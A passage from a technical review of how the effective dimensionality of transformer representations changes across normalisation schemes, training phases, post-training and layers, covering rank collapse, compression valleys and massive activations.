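Normalisation placement also affects how many dimensions a feed-forward block gains from extra width. In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen varied the expanded width of the feed-forward blocks in their 12-layer GPT-2 model from one to eight times the model width of 768. They compared Pre-Norm, Post-Norm and Li, Yin and Liu's Mix-LN, which uses Post-Norm in the first quarter of the layers and Pre-Norm in the rest. The table shows the post-activation participation ratio at the end of training. Each entry gives the median over the 12 layers, followed by a layer's typical deviation from that median.

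| Expanded width | Pre-Norm | Mix-LN | Post-Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 292 ± 62 | 137 ± 111 | 95 ± 65 |
| 1,536 | 573 ± 149 | 184 ± 126 | 142 ± 104 |
| 2,304 | 831 ± 238 | 247 ± 233 | 151 ± 147 |
| 3,072 | 1,002 ± 354 | 274 ± 224 | 240 ± 231 |
| 3,840 | 1,275 ± 333 | 278 ± 234 | 117 ± 110 |
| 4,608 | 1,562 ± 429 | 159 ± 142 | 91 ± 83 |
| 5,376 | 1,721 ± 244 | 251 ± 201 | 94 ± 84 |
| 6,144 | 1,822 ± 370 | 233 ± 187 | 71 ± 62 |

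With Pre-Norm, the participation ratio rises with each increase in width, and its share of the width falls only from 38% to 30%. With Post-Norm, it peaks at the standard width of 3,072, then declines to about 1% of the width. Mix-LN falls between the two, but its participation ratio increases little beyond a width of 2,304. Layers differ widely from one another in both the Mix-LN and Post-Norm models.

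These gaps are much larger than the differences in performance. At the standard width, the Pre-Norm model has about four times the participation ratio of the Post-Norm model, but its perplexity is only 4% lower (2.714 versus 2.830). The low values for Post-Norm show that a few directions hold most of the variance in the hidden layer. Its tokens had not become identical, since a model with identical tokens could not predict code this well.

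The ranking also changes with the architecture. In a LLaMA-style model with 70 million parameters, Post-Norm had the lowest perplexity of the three, and Pre-Norm had the lowest spectral entropy in the deeper layers.

### Attempts to combine the two

Mix-LN uses Post-Norm in the first quarter of the network and Pre-Norm in the rest, based on the gradient pattern that Li, Yin and Liu observed. Post-Norm keeps gradients strong in later layers but weakens them in earlier ones, and each additional Post-Norm layer weakens them further. Using Post-Norm in only the first quarter should therefore limit this weakening while reducing the number of Pre-Norm layers that could become idle. They chose the proportion by testing several on a model with 250 million parameters.

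The table compares their perplexities on C4 with those that Jha and Reagen obtained from similar models. The two studies used different training lengths for some sizes, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Jha and Reagen left out Post-Norm at the two larger sizes because it is unstable there.

| Study | Parameters | Pre-Norm | Mix-LN | Post-Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Yin and Liu | 71 million | 34.8 | 33.1 | 35.2 |
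| Jha and Reagen | 70 million | 34.2 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
| Li, Yin and Liu | 130 million | 26.8 | 26.1 | 27.0 |
| Jha and Reagen | 130 million | 26.4 | 26.8 | 26.7 |
| Li, Yin and Liu | 250 million | 21.9 | 21.4 | 1,409 |
| Jha and Reagen | 250 million | 24.5 | 24.2 | – |
| Li, Yin and Liu | 1 billion | 18.7 | 18.2 | 1,412 |
| Jha and Reagen | 1.3 billion | 21.2 | 1,457 | – |

Mix-LN beat Pre-Norm at every size in the original study, but in the second study it did worse at 130 million parameters and collapsed after 7,000 steps at 1.3 billion. Placing the Post-Norm layers first is risky because, if they make the tokens identical, the Pre-Norm layers after them cannot separate the tokens again.

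The failed runs have very similar perplexities, as one would expect if all these networks had fallen back on predicting the token frequencies of C4. Confirming this would require comparing their losses with the loss from predicting those frequencies.

*Peri-LN* (2025) studies a scheme that normalises both the input and the output of each block but leaves the residual stream unscaled. Gradients still flow directly through the skip connections, as in Pre-Norm. Normalising the output controls its size, so larger weights inside the block can no longer make the stream grow exponentially. The stream still grows with depth, however, so later blocks tend to change it less relative to its size.

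KEEL, the Post-Norm design by Chen and Wei that multiplies the skip connection by the number of blocks $L$, also normalises the input of each block:

$$h_\ell = \mathrm{Norm}\big(L\,h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1}))\big).$$

Along the skip connections, each normalisation now multiplies the gradient by about $L/\sqrt{L^2+1}$, and the product over all $L$ blocks approaches 1 as the network gets deeper. The larger skip connection also divides the amount of attention in Wang and colleagues' formula by $L^2$. At initialisation, the ratio of shared to unshared squared norm in a 96-block network would then grow by less than 0.1% in total, instead of 157-fold. By this estimate, KEEL counteracts both stages of the collapse.

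The inner normalisation was essential. When Chen and Wei scaled the skip connection without it, both stability and final performance were worse than with Pre-Norm.

Stability was measured by steadily raising the learning rate until training broke down. With 64 blocks, the highest stable learning rate was 0.0003 for Post-Norm, 0.0009 for Mix-LN, 0.0077 for Pre-Norm and 0.0101 for KEEL. With 512 blocks, Mix-LN lost most of its advantage over Post-Norm, as its limit fell to 0.00035 compared with Post-Norm's 0.00028. The limits for Pre-Norm and KEEL were still much higher, at 0.0047 and 0.0063.

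KEEL's better results do not come only from its tolerance of high learning rates. Chen and Wei trained 512-block models at three rates and averaged their scores on 14 benchmarks.

| Maximum learning rate | Pre-Norm | KEEL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0015 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| 0.003 | 49.4 | 52.7 |
| 0.006 | 52.3 | 55.5 |

KEEL was ahead at every rate, and its lead was larger at the two higher ones. It also scored about three points more than a Pre-Norm model with the same number of parameters but a quarter of the depth and twice the width. KEEL's lead on a set of six benchmarks was smaller with less training data, at 1.2 points after 10 billion tokens and 1.5 after 40 billion.

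Learning rates may also explain conflicting results for DeepNorm, an earlier Post-Norm variant that multiplies the skip connection by $L^{1/4}$ and starts with smaller weights. Li, Yin and Liu used one learning rate for all designs of a given size, and their DeepNorm model with 1 billion parameters failed with a perplexity of 1,411. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes widening the residual stream, tuned the learning rate separately for each design and depth. In those tests, DeepNorm was the only existing design whose loss kept improving as layers were added, up to 512. Post-Norm diverged from 192 layers onwards, while Peri-LN and LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96. Pre-Norm stopped improving after 256 layers and was worse at 512.

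## How does effective dimensionality change over the course of training?

Networks that train successfully also go through a collapse, but it later reverses. Li and colleagues tracked this in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and in two OLMo-2 models. The loss fell almost steadily throughout training, while the RankMe of the last-token vectors fell, rose and fell again.

### Three phases of pretraining

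RankMe first fell during what Li and colleagues call the "warmup" phase, while the learning rate was still rising. The vectors collapsed onto a few dominant directions, and early checkpoints produced repetitive text largely unrelated to the context. RankMe then grew two- to threefold in the "entropy-seeking" phase and declined in the "compression-seeking" phase, as variance concentrated along the dominant directions again. Intermediate layers went through the same sequence. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, trained on about 4 trillion tokens, showed signs of a further expansion and contraction late in training.

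To find out what the models learned in each phase, the researchers compared Pythia's predictions with those of a counting model. The counting model finds the longest ending of the context that occurs anywhere in the training data and predicts the tokens that followed it. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the matched ending was at most five tokens long in 89% of cases, so agreement with the counting model mostly reflects knowledge of short word sequences. Agreement rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

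Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both the expansion and the contraction. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly around when agreement with the counting model stopped improving, so most of the gain came during the contraction. Li and colleagues conclude that the models learn to use longer contexts in this phase. But TriviaQA also requires facts that the question doesn't contain, so the gain could come from stored knowledge as much as from longer contexts. The minor directions still matter after the contraction, since SciQ accuracy drops sharply if a model keeps only its largest directions.

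### A toy model of expansion and contraction

Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a model small enough to analyse. It computes a feature vector for each input with a linear map and multiplies the feature matrix $F$ by a weight matrix $W$ to score every token in the vocabulary. Let $A$ be the matrix of predicted probabilities minus the correct answers. With learning rate $\eta$, gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss changes the two matrices at the rates

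$$\dot F = -\eta A W^\top, \qquad \dot W = -\eta F^\top A.$$

If $F^\top F = WW^\top$ at the start, the two matrices keep the same singular values throughout training, and each singular value changes in proportion to its own size:

$$\dot\sigma_i = \eta\, g_i\, \sigma_i.$$

The factor $g_i$ measures how well direction $i$ matches the current errors. Frequent tokens cause most of the error at first, so the model learns to separate them first. As its predictions for these tokens become more confident, the features spread out and RankMe rises. Rare tokens separate later, and if the feature vectors have fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, the model has to reuse existing directions for them. The largest singular value then grows faster than the others, and RankMe falls.

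Proportional growth alone would not lower the effective rank. If singular values of 3 and 1 both double, their shares of the total stay the same. The effective rank falls only if the growth rate $g_i$ is larger for the dominant direction, in which case the ratio between the singular values compounds. With growth rates of 2% and 1% per step, a ratio of 3 becomes about 8 after 100 steps.

The contraction disappeared when all tokens were equally frequent or when the model had three dimensions for four tokens. Replacing the cross-entropy loss with squared error produced an expansion that soon levelled off. Real language models resemble the version that contracts, because some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the width. But the toy model has no attention, and its inputs are perpendicular, so learning from one input never changes the prediction for another.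 The illustrated version also has only two feature dimensions, which limits its effective rank to between 1 and 2. The toy model shows that skewed frequencies and a narrow representation can produce an expansion followed by a contraction, but not that they do so in a transformer.

### The early collapse, task by task

Billa examined the early collapse more closely in six Pre-Norm transformers with GELU, ranging from 405,000 to 151 million parameters. Each model learned eight tasks at once, at three levels of difficulty. A task counted as learned once accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints in a row. The table shows how many training steps this took at the middle level of difficulty.

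| Task | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying tokens | 700 | 400 |
| Reversing tokens | 700 | 400 |
| Comparing two numbers | 400 | 100 |
| Parity of a bit string | 900 | 900 |
| Sorting numbers | 1,100 | 500 |
| Addition | 5,700 | 2,600 |
| Modular arithmetic | 6,500 | 3,500 |
| Multiplication | 6,900 | 3,400 |

The RankMe of the final-layer vectors dropped sharply between steps 200 and 1,000 for every task in every model, then recovered. Its lowest value was about 2.0 in all six models for modular arithmetic, but was higher in larger models for multiplication.

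Billa suggests that the floor of 2 reflects the minimum number of dimensions a task needs. Modular arithmetic works like a clock face, and a circle fits in two dimensions. But the models reached this floor well before they could do most of the modular arithmetic, and every difficulty level mixed at least three different moduli, each of which would need its own circle. Uncentred RankMe is also low whenever the vectors share a large common component. The floor is consistent with a circular representation, but establishing one would require examining the vectors directly.

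In all 32 combinations of task and model that Billa checked, the deepest layers had the lowest RankMe when the collapse was most severe. At that point, the 25-million-parameter model trained on modular arithmetic had a RankMe of 14.8 in its first layer and 2.3 in its last. By the time the model had learned the task, RankMe had recovered in the middle layers but was still low in the last layer.

Billa describes this as a collapse spreading from the output towards the input, and suggests that the layers nearest the loss adapt first because they receive the strongest gradient. The comparison at the minimum shows how far each layer fell but not which fell first. Freezing one layer of the smallest model for the first 1,000 steps did not settle the cause either. With the output layer frozen, the model learned three-digit addition at step 33,500 instead of step 19,500, and with the input layer frozen,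 it learned it at step 11,500. With a different random seed, freezing either layer delayed learning. The same model had learned the task by step 7,500 in the main experiment, so the learning time varied between runs with no frozen layers by almost as much as the longest of these delays.

### Does the collapse predict a new ability?

Billa argues that RankMe is a precursor of ability, meaning it changes before the model learns the task. The relevant change is when RankMe reaches its lowest point in the first 10,000 steps. At the middle difficulty level, all six models reached this point before they learned addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. The result held for three random seeds.

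This test is easy to pass. Every task reached its floor by about step 1,000, and the hard tasks are those that took thousands of steps to learn, so the collapse almost had to come first. A warning issued at step 1,000, regardless of any measurement, would have done as well. Two other measures, based on the curvature of the loss and the diversity of the gradients, also preceded learning on every hard task in the smallest model, although Billa considers them too noisy for monitoring.

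A useful predictor should also help tell which of several hard tasks a model will learn first. RankMe measured early in training separated easy from hard tasks with 93% agreement, but within each group it predicted the order of learning no better than chance.

The claim also depends on how learning is defined. If a task counts as learned once the log-probability of the correct answer has covered half the distance from its initial to its final value, the collapse came first for all the hard tasks in the smallest model, but for only 22% of them in the 85-million-parameter model. Billa rejects this definition because accuracy at that point is at most 15%. That is reasonable for judging when a model can do the task, but the result also shows that larger models were already improving on most hard tasks before the collapse reached its lowest point.

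Billa also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct next token from the final-layer vectors. The probes got many tokens right before the model could do the task, which suggests that the vectors already held useful information. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counted single tokens for the probes and whole answers for the model. In two-digit addition, the smallest model's probe got 75% of tokens right, and the model got 43% of answers right. Three independent tokens at 75% would all be correct 42% of the time, so the scoring could explain the whole difference. It explains less for copying five tokens, where the probe's 81% would give 35% of whole answers by the same calculation, but the model got none right.

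The early collapse also appeared in three Pythia models. RankMe fell by 50–90% within the first 32 to 256 steps on all seven sets of prompts, then partly recovered. Throughout training, the order of the sets by RankMe was nearly the same in the 160-million and 2.8-billion-parameter models, which Billa takes as evidence that small models can be used to forecast the geometry of large ones. Some of this agreement would arise anyway, because both models were given the same prompts and RankMe has a low maximum on the smallest sets.

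None of the seven sets showed a gap between the collapse and the ability, so Billa searched for a harder test and found logical deduction, which requires working out an order from several clues. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, RankMe on these prompts reached its lowest value at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was zero until step 10,000, reached 24% at step 50,000 and ended at 50%. Billa counts this as a precursor that came about 49,000 steps before the ability.

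The 410-million-parameter model is a counterexample. Its RankMe also reached a floor at step 32, at nearly the same value (6.8 compared with 7.8), but its accuracy peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%. Billa concludes that RankMe can show whether a model will gain an ability, though not when. Here, however, RankMe collapsed similarly in both models and only one succeeded.

### Why the early collapse reverses

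The Post-Norm models that Wang and colleagues studied never recovered from their collapse. None of these studies compares the two kinds of collapse directly, so any explanation of the difference is an inference from separate experiments.

One likely reason is that the early collapse is less complete than in the failed Post-Norm runs, which left the tokens of a sequence nearly identical. Billa, like Li and colleagues, measured vectors from many inputs, and vectors with a RankMe of 2 or 8 can still differ greatly. The loss in the OLMo-2 and Pythia models kept falling, so the networks must still have been distinguishing their inputs in useful ways. Later layers can use the differences that remain.

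The gradient can probably also reach the layers that need to change, because Pythia, OLMo-2 and Billa's models all leave the residual stream unscaled and so avoid the shrinking gradients of a collapsed Post-Norm network. In a healthy network, the training objective then favors representations that use more directions, because predicting specific word sequences takes more directions than predicting which tokens are common.

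Normalisation placement can't be the whole explanation, since the same Post-Norm model trained well at a lower learning rate. A direct test would be to train matched Pre-Norm and Post-Norm models and record both RankMe and token similarity from the first step. If the inference is right, token similarity in the Pre-Norm model should stay well below 1 while RankMe falls, and RankMe should also fall temporarily in a Post-Norm run that trains well.

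### Changes after pretraining

Li and colleagues also measured RankMe during the three stages of post-training that turned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into Tülu 3.1, an openly released assistant.

| Stage | What the model trains on | RankMe |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example responses to instructions | Rises |
| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of responses, one marked as better | Rises |
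| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Its own answers, which a program checks | Falls |

They point out that the preference optimisation loss has the same form as a contrastive loss, which trains a network to tell matching examples from non-matching ones. Contrastive training is known to raise the dimensionality of image networks' representations. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning raises dimensionality because the model memorises particular instructions and responses, which makes it somewhat less robust.

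To test this idea, they fine-tuned checkpoints of the smaller OLMo-2 model on a dataset of human-assistant conversations. Checkpoints from later in pretraining, which had higher RankMe, reached a lower loss on new conversations from the same dataset. On a different instruction dataset, the loss levelled off or rose slightly. The gap between models fine-tuned on the two datasets also widened. When another language model judged their responses, the conversation-trained model's win rate fell from 14% to 9%. Longer pretraining changes much besides RankMe, so the experiment can't show that the higher rank made the models less robust.

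The contraction under reinforcement learning coincided with less varied answers. Li and colleagues gave the model competition mathematics problems and counted a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts was correct. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more problems than before with 16 attempts but fewer with 256. Rare solutions matter more when the model has more attempts. A problem that a model solves on 2% of attempts has a 28% chance of being counted as solved with 16 attempts and a 99% chance with 256. The model had apparently become more reliable on some problems and lost rare solutions to others. Since the training stages used different data and ran in a fixed order, the study doesn't separate the effect of each training method from that of its data.

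Fine-tuning on a very different kind of data can raise rank in some layers and lower it in others. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-0.6B to forecast time series by dividing numerical values into 1,024 bins and treating each bin as a token. They compared it with the same architecture trained from random weights. They computed effective rank from the eigenvalues of the centred covariance, excluding the first position to avoid its massive activations.

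| Starting weights | Input | Mean effective rank at the start | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Time series | 440 | 10 |
| Language model | Time series | 50 | 27 |
| Language model | Text | 165 | 25 |

The random network lost rank in nearly all of its 28 layers, mostly within 500 steps. In the language model, the early and late layers lost rank on time series, but the middle layers, from about the 8th to the 17th, gained rank. Roger and colleagues interpret this as the middle layers reusing structure they had learned from text. On text, the model's rank fell and its predictions became much worse, so it was forgetting language.

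The pretrained model seemed to skip the early collapse. This suggests that a new network's collapse is partly the loss of random spread from its initial weights, and that spread carries little useful information. This would also help explain why rank can fall sharply while the model improves rapidly. The final rank also depended on the starting point, even though the two networks represented simple waveforms in very similar ways. The study covers a single small model, so it is unclear whether the pattern across layers holds for other models.

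### Changes in the weights

Roger and colleagues also fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which limits the change in each weight matrix to a low rank, here 4 or 8. When they applied it only to the attention weights, the model kept most of its advantage over random initialisation. A randomly initialised network needed about 5.2 times as many training steps to match it, compared with 6.8 times for full fine-tuning. A low-rank change to the weights can therefore have a large effect on the model. The rank of a weight change is a different quantity from the rank of the representations, and one can change without the other.

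In *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023) multiplied the attention query matrix by the key matrix and the value matrix by the output matrix, then tracked how each product differed from its initial value. In image transformers and GPT-2, the stable rank of this difference grew gradually during training but stayed low compared with that of the initial weights.

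Their theory explains such growth in a simplified transformer, which has diagonal attention matrices and very small initial weights. Each diagonal entry of a product matrix is the product of two weights, $u$ and $v$. The gradient of $u$ is proportional to $v$ and the gradient of $v$ to $u$, so while both are small, their sum grows exponentially:

$$u + v \approx \alpha\, e^{gt}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial scale and $g$ measures how much the loss would fall if the entry grew. If $\alpha$ is 0.0001 and two entries have growth rates of 2 and 1, the faster one reaches a size of 1 at time 4.6, when the slower one is still 0.01. The loss therefore stays flat at first, drops quickly as one entry grows large, and flattens again until the next one does. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that each such stage raises the rank by at most one. The proof excludes ReLU and assumes infinitely small training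 steps, but the experiments used ordinary weight matrices and the Adam optimiser. Smaller initial weights made the stages clearer and the final rank lower.

*From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (Chen and Luo, 2025) gives a theoretical account of falling rank in the weight matrices themselves, for a one-layer transformer trained on binary classification from small initial weights. At first, almost all the learning happens in the value and feed-forward matrices. The queries and keys have much weaker gradients because they affect the output only through an extra product of two small matrices. The rows of the value matrix gradually align with a single direction, which Chen and Luo call condensation.

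The query and key matrices start to change once the other weights have nearly settled. Their equations are then

$$\dot W_Q = B\,W_K, \qquad \dot W_K = B^\top W_Q,$$

where $B$ depends on the data and the other weights and stays almost constant. Each direction grows exponentially at a rate equal to the corresponding singular value of $B$. If the two largest are 1 and 0.8, the leading direction gains a factor of about 55 on the next one by time 20. After rescaling to a fixed size, both matrices approach rank one. Nothing in this process has to shrink, because one direction simply outgrows the rest. Attention scores then depend mainly on one feature of each token, but the tokens themselves can stay distinct.

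Chen and Luo saw the same sequence in a two-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia text, with GELU and skip connections but no normalisation. Their proof relies on assumptions about how the weights behave in each stage, and they checked these assumptions in experiments on artificial data.

The rising rank in one study and the falling rank in the other can result from the same process. If a weight matrix has 100 singular values of 1 and training increases one of them by 50, the stable rank of the matrix falls from 100 to about 1.04, while the change to the matrix has rank one. If training then increases a second singular value by 50, the stable rank rises to about 2.04 and the change has rank two. The weights lose effective dimensionality at first because their random initial values give them a high one, whereas the change starts at zero, so its effective dimensionality can only rise from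 there.

Both theories depend on small initial weights, and full-scale language models can behave differently. In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) measured the effective rank of the matrices that write attention and feed-forward outputs to the residual stream in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Effective rank as a share of the available dimensions stabilised early in the larger models but kept falling in the smaller ones, especially in later layers. Attention layers whose weights kept a high effective rank also tended to settle into their final behaviour sooner, though Diehl Martinez and colleagues note that this is only a correlation.

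In all but the smallest of these models, the feed-forward matrices kept a high effective rank throughout training. Yet Billa found that RankMe dropped by at least half in the first few hundred steps of Pythia's training. The early collapse of the representations therefore doesn't require a matching collapse of the weights. A matrix with a high effective rank can still produce vectors that vary along only a few directions, because its outputs also depend on how its inputs are spread out.

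## How does effective dimensionality vary from layer to layer in a trained model?

In many trained language models, the effective rank of a prompt's token vectors falls sharply after the first few layers, stays low through the middle of the network and rises again near the end. Researchers call this dip a compression valley. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to a massive activation, in which the first token's vector becomes so long that its direction dominates the spectrum. If this is right, we can infer little about the other tokens from the valley.

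Researchers ran 7,500 school mathematics problems through six models with 410 million to about 8 billion parameters, and single prompts through models with up to 120 billion. At each layer, they computed the spectral entropy (the logarithm of the effective rank, calculated from eigenvalues) without subtracting the mean. The entropy dropped at the layer where the first token's vector suddenly lengthened, typically by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. In each model, this layer was the same for every prompt. Layer-to-layer changes in the entropy and in the vector's length had an average correlation of −0.9.

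### How one long vector lowers effective rank

Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the total squared length of all the others. Along the first token's direction, the squared coordinates of all tokens add up to $M + \alpha R$, where $\alpha$ is the share of the other tokens' squared length that lies along that direction. The largest squared singular value is at least as big as the total along any single direction, so the largest direction's share of the squared length is at least

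$$q = \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}.$$

For a given $q$, entropy is highest when the remaining directions divide the rest equally. With $r$ directions in total, this gives

$$\ln(\mathrm{erank}) \le -q \ln q - (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{r-1}.$$

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 mutually perpendicular token vectors, the first of length 315 and the rest of length 1. The first token then accounts for 99% of the total squared length. The upper bound on the entropy is 0.125, so the effective rank cannot exceed about 1.13, however varied the other tokens are. Without the first token, the effective rank would be 999.

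The effective rank of the same matrix is about 330 when computed from singular values, so a study that uses singular values may find a shallow valley, or none, where a study that uses eigenvalues would find a deep one.

In Pythia-410M, the bound almost equalled the measured entropy in the middle layers, and $\alpha R$ was small compared with $M$. The length of the first token's vector therefore accounts for nearly all the compression there.

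### Where the long vector comes from

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the massive activation in Qwen3-4B to layer 7. Before that layer, the first token's vector is about as long as the other tokens' vectors. The normalisation before the layer's feed-forward block has unusually large learned scales for some entries, and the first token's vector is concentrated in those entries. The feed-forward block amplifies it further, to several hundred times its previous size. Skip connections carry the result to later layers, where the vector keeps nearly the same length and direction, whatever the prompt.

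Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early blocks introduce the massive activations in Llama and Qwen models. They worked out the mechanism in Llama 2 7B, whose gated feed-forward blocks multiply two projections of the same input. For the affected tokens, SiLU passes its input almost unchanged, so entry $k$ of the block's output is approximately

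$$\lambda_k\,(s^\top h)^2,$$

where $h$ is the normalised input and $s$ is a direction common to all the affected entries. The factor $\lambda_k$ is very large for only a few entries. Doubling the input's component along $s$ quadruples the output, so a token that points along $s$ gets a few enormous entries, while most tokens are barely affected.

The first token points along $s$ because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. Each attention block therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text. More than 98% of the vocabulary produced a massive activation when placed first, but rarely did so in later positions. Full stops and line breaks can also produce massive activations, because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

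Gating makes this amplification efficient but is not essential. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different blocks. The largest activation was 3,818 with SwiGLU, 3,369 with GELU, and 637 when attention blocks replaced all the feed-forward blocks.

Researchers disagree about how massive activations arise. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an earlier explanation holds for only a few models. It finds that a single entry of the feed-forward block's input controls massive activations, which appear once that entry passes a threshold. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) attributes their growth during training to weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. But when Sun and colleagues turned weight decay off, the largest activation rose to 12,275.

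### Does the valley mean that information is lost?

To test whether the massive activation causes the valley, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the feed-forward block's update to the first token only. In LLaMA3 8B, doing this in the first layer kept the entropy at 0.4 to 0.5, when it would otherwise fall to 0.02. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activation builds up in several stages. Removing one stage made the valley shallower, and removing all of them eliminated it.

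The first token therefore causes the extreme drop, but the remaining entropy is hard to interpret. The paper gives the values in bits but also calls the quantity "normalized entropy", so 0.5 could mean 0.5 bits, which is an effective rank of only 1.4, or half of the maximum entropy, which is an effective rank of about 14 for a 200-token prompt. Either way, the other tokens use far fewer directions than are available. A vector common to all of them could explain this, since the measure does not centre the representations.

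The network can preserve differences between tokens in these layers even when effective rank is low. A Pre-Norm block normalises each token separately before reading it, so the length of the first token's vector does not obscure the others. Eliasof showed that these differences still affect the model's answers, using pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differed in one answer option. At about the layer where effective rank is lowest, Eliasof copied the token vectors of the changed option from one prompt into the other. The copied option became the model's top choice in about 10% of cases (confidence interval 3% to 18%). In 70 of 72 comparisons, copying increased the model's preference for that option reliably more than control changes did, including random changes of equal size.

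When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the vectors at each layer, accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, where compression is strong.

### Would a valley remain without the first token?

Eliasof measured the effective rank of centred token vectors in 14 language models on 12 sets of multiple-choice questions. The lowest sampled value occurred at a layer between the first and last in 99.97% of the nearly 20,000 prompt-model pairs. The share was still 91% when Eliasof scaled the centred vectors to equal length.

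A single long vector could still be the cause of this second result, because the vectors were centred before they were scaled. If the first token is long enough, the mean points along its direction, and subtracting the mean gives every other token a large component along that direction too. Scaling the vectors afterwards cannot remove this component. The table shows the effect for 100 perpendicular tokens, with the first token 1,000 times as long as the others.

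| Treatment of the vectors | Effective rank from eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| Centre | 1.0 |
| Centre, then scale to equal length | 1.1 |
| Scale to equal length, then centre | 99 |
| Leave out the first token | 99 |

The position of the minimum also suggests that the first token causes it. In Qwen2.5-7B, Eliasof found the minimum at around the fourth of 28 layers. The feed-forward block in that layer is one of the two that Sun and colleagues found to create the massive activation in the same model. The minimum stayed at the same layer when Eliasof reworded the instructions, reordered the answers or replaced an answer, as expected if it came from a vector that hardly depends on the text.

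Two other studies limited the first token's influence. *Gated Subspace Inference* measured effective rank on normalised vectors and found that it grew with depth. Roger and colleagues excluded the first position. Their mean effective rank for Qwen3-0.6B on text was far above the values near 1 in the deep valleys, but an average over layers could hide a milder dip. A direct test would measure effective rank at each layer for the same models and prompts, with and without the first token.

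Changing the normalisation is another way to test whether massive activations cause the valley. Sun and colleagues added a second normalisation at the output of each block, similar to the Peri-LN design. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. A variant that normalised only the queries, the keys and the block output reduced the largest activation to 92, with a perplexity of 10.0. If massive activations do cause the valley, it should be much shallower in these models, even though they predict text just as well.

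### Mixing, compression and refinement

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that language models process text in three phases. In roughly the first 20% of layers, attention is spread broadly and mixes information between tokens. From there to about 85% of the depth, the massive activation compresses the representation, and many attention heads direct most of their weight to the first token, which is then called an attention sink. In the last layers, the token vectors become more equal in length, and attention focuses on particular positions, such as the current or previous token.

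The value vector of an attention sink is close to zero, so a head that attends mainly to the sink adds little to the other tokens. The middle layers therefore do less of the averaging that makes tokens alike. In a compression valley, measured dimensionality is lowest where attention merges the tokens least, which is the opposite of what happens in the collapse that Dong and colleagues described.

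Attention sinks and compression are less closely linked than the theory suggests. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that the sink persisted in some cases after they removed the compression. When Sun and colleagues replaced normalisation with a bounded function applied to each entry, the largest activation fell to 153, but the share of heads with an attention sink rose from 46% to 61%. So a model can have sinks without massive activations, and probably without a deep valley.

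Effective rank can also rise again after the valley in more than one way. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the other tokens' vectors usually grow in length until the first token's no longer dominates. Sun and colleagues found late blocks that cancel the massive activation by adding values of the opposite sign. Both changes reduce the first token's share of the total squared length, so effective rank would rise even if the other tokens did not become more varied relative to one another.

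Eliasof argues more specifically that the model uses the late layers, where effective rank rises, to compare the possible answers. When Eliasof replaced the answers with placeholders of similar length, the valley remained, but the answer positions became less strongly related in the late layers. The late structure therefore depends on the prompt's content, but the experiment does not show how much of the rise in effective rank comes from comparing answers.

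### Trained and random weights

The valley develops during training. In Pythia-410M, Eliasof found an almost flat profile at initialisation and a growing dip at later checkpoints.

Random networks behaved differently in experiments on token clustering in GPT-2, which compared trained models with networks whose random weights had the same norms as the trained ones. In the random version of GPT-2 Large, most pairs of tokens had a cosine similarity above 0.9 by the fifth layer, and effective rank fell quickly. In the trained GPT-2 models, effective rank dropped at the start, then tended to rise slowly before dropping again at the end.

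The two results for random weights are compatible. Pythia's initial weights are much smaller than its trained ones, so each block changes the residual stream less. Eliasof also centred the vectors, which hides any convergence towards a common vector. A network does not pass through a state with random weights and trained norms during training. The GPT-2 comparison shows that large weights alone would merge the tokens, and that training produces particular weights that keep them apart.

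In a simplified transformer, theory predicts that tokens first gather into clusters and later merge into a single point. The trained models each had about 50 clusters, containing roughly half of the tokens. Versions of GPT-2 with random weights had fewer and tighter clusters. ALBERT, which applies the same layer repeatedly, gives further evidence that training counteracts the merging. The trained base version kept its effective rank through the 12 layers used in training, but lost it when the layer was applied more times than that.

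The trained models all used about 250 dimensions by this measure, although their widths ranged from 768 to more than 1,600. This is probably because the number of tokens limits the rank, and most prompts had between 300 and 512 tokens. The experiments also computed effective rank from singular values, which makes a valley caused by one long vector much less visible.

### Time series, retrieval and position encoding

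Rank grows with depth in Chronos, a forecasting model that processes a series of numbers much as a language model processes text. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) call this growth the "flow-of-ranks" in *Understanding Transformers for Time Series*. They measure it by numerical rank, the number of singular values above a chosen fraction of the largest. Chronos starts with a low numerical rank because its embedding maps the inputs, which are points on a number line, to a simple curve. Even for a constant series of zeros, the smaller singular values grew from layer to layer.

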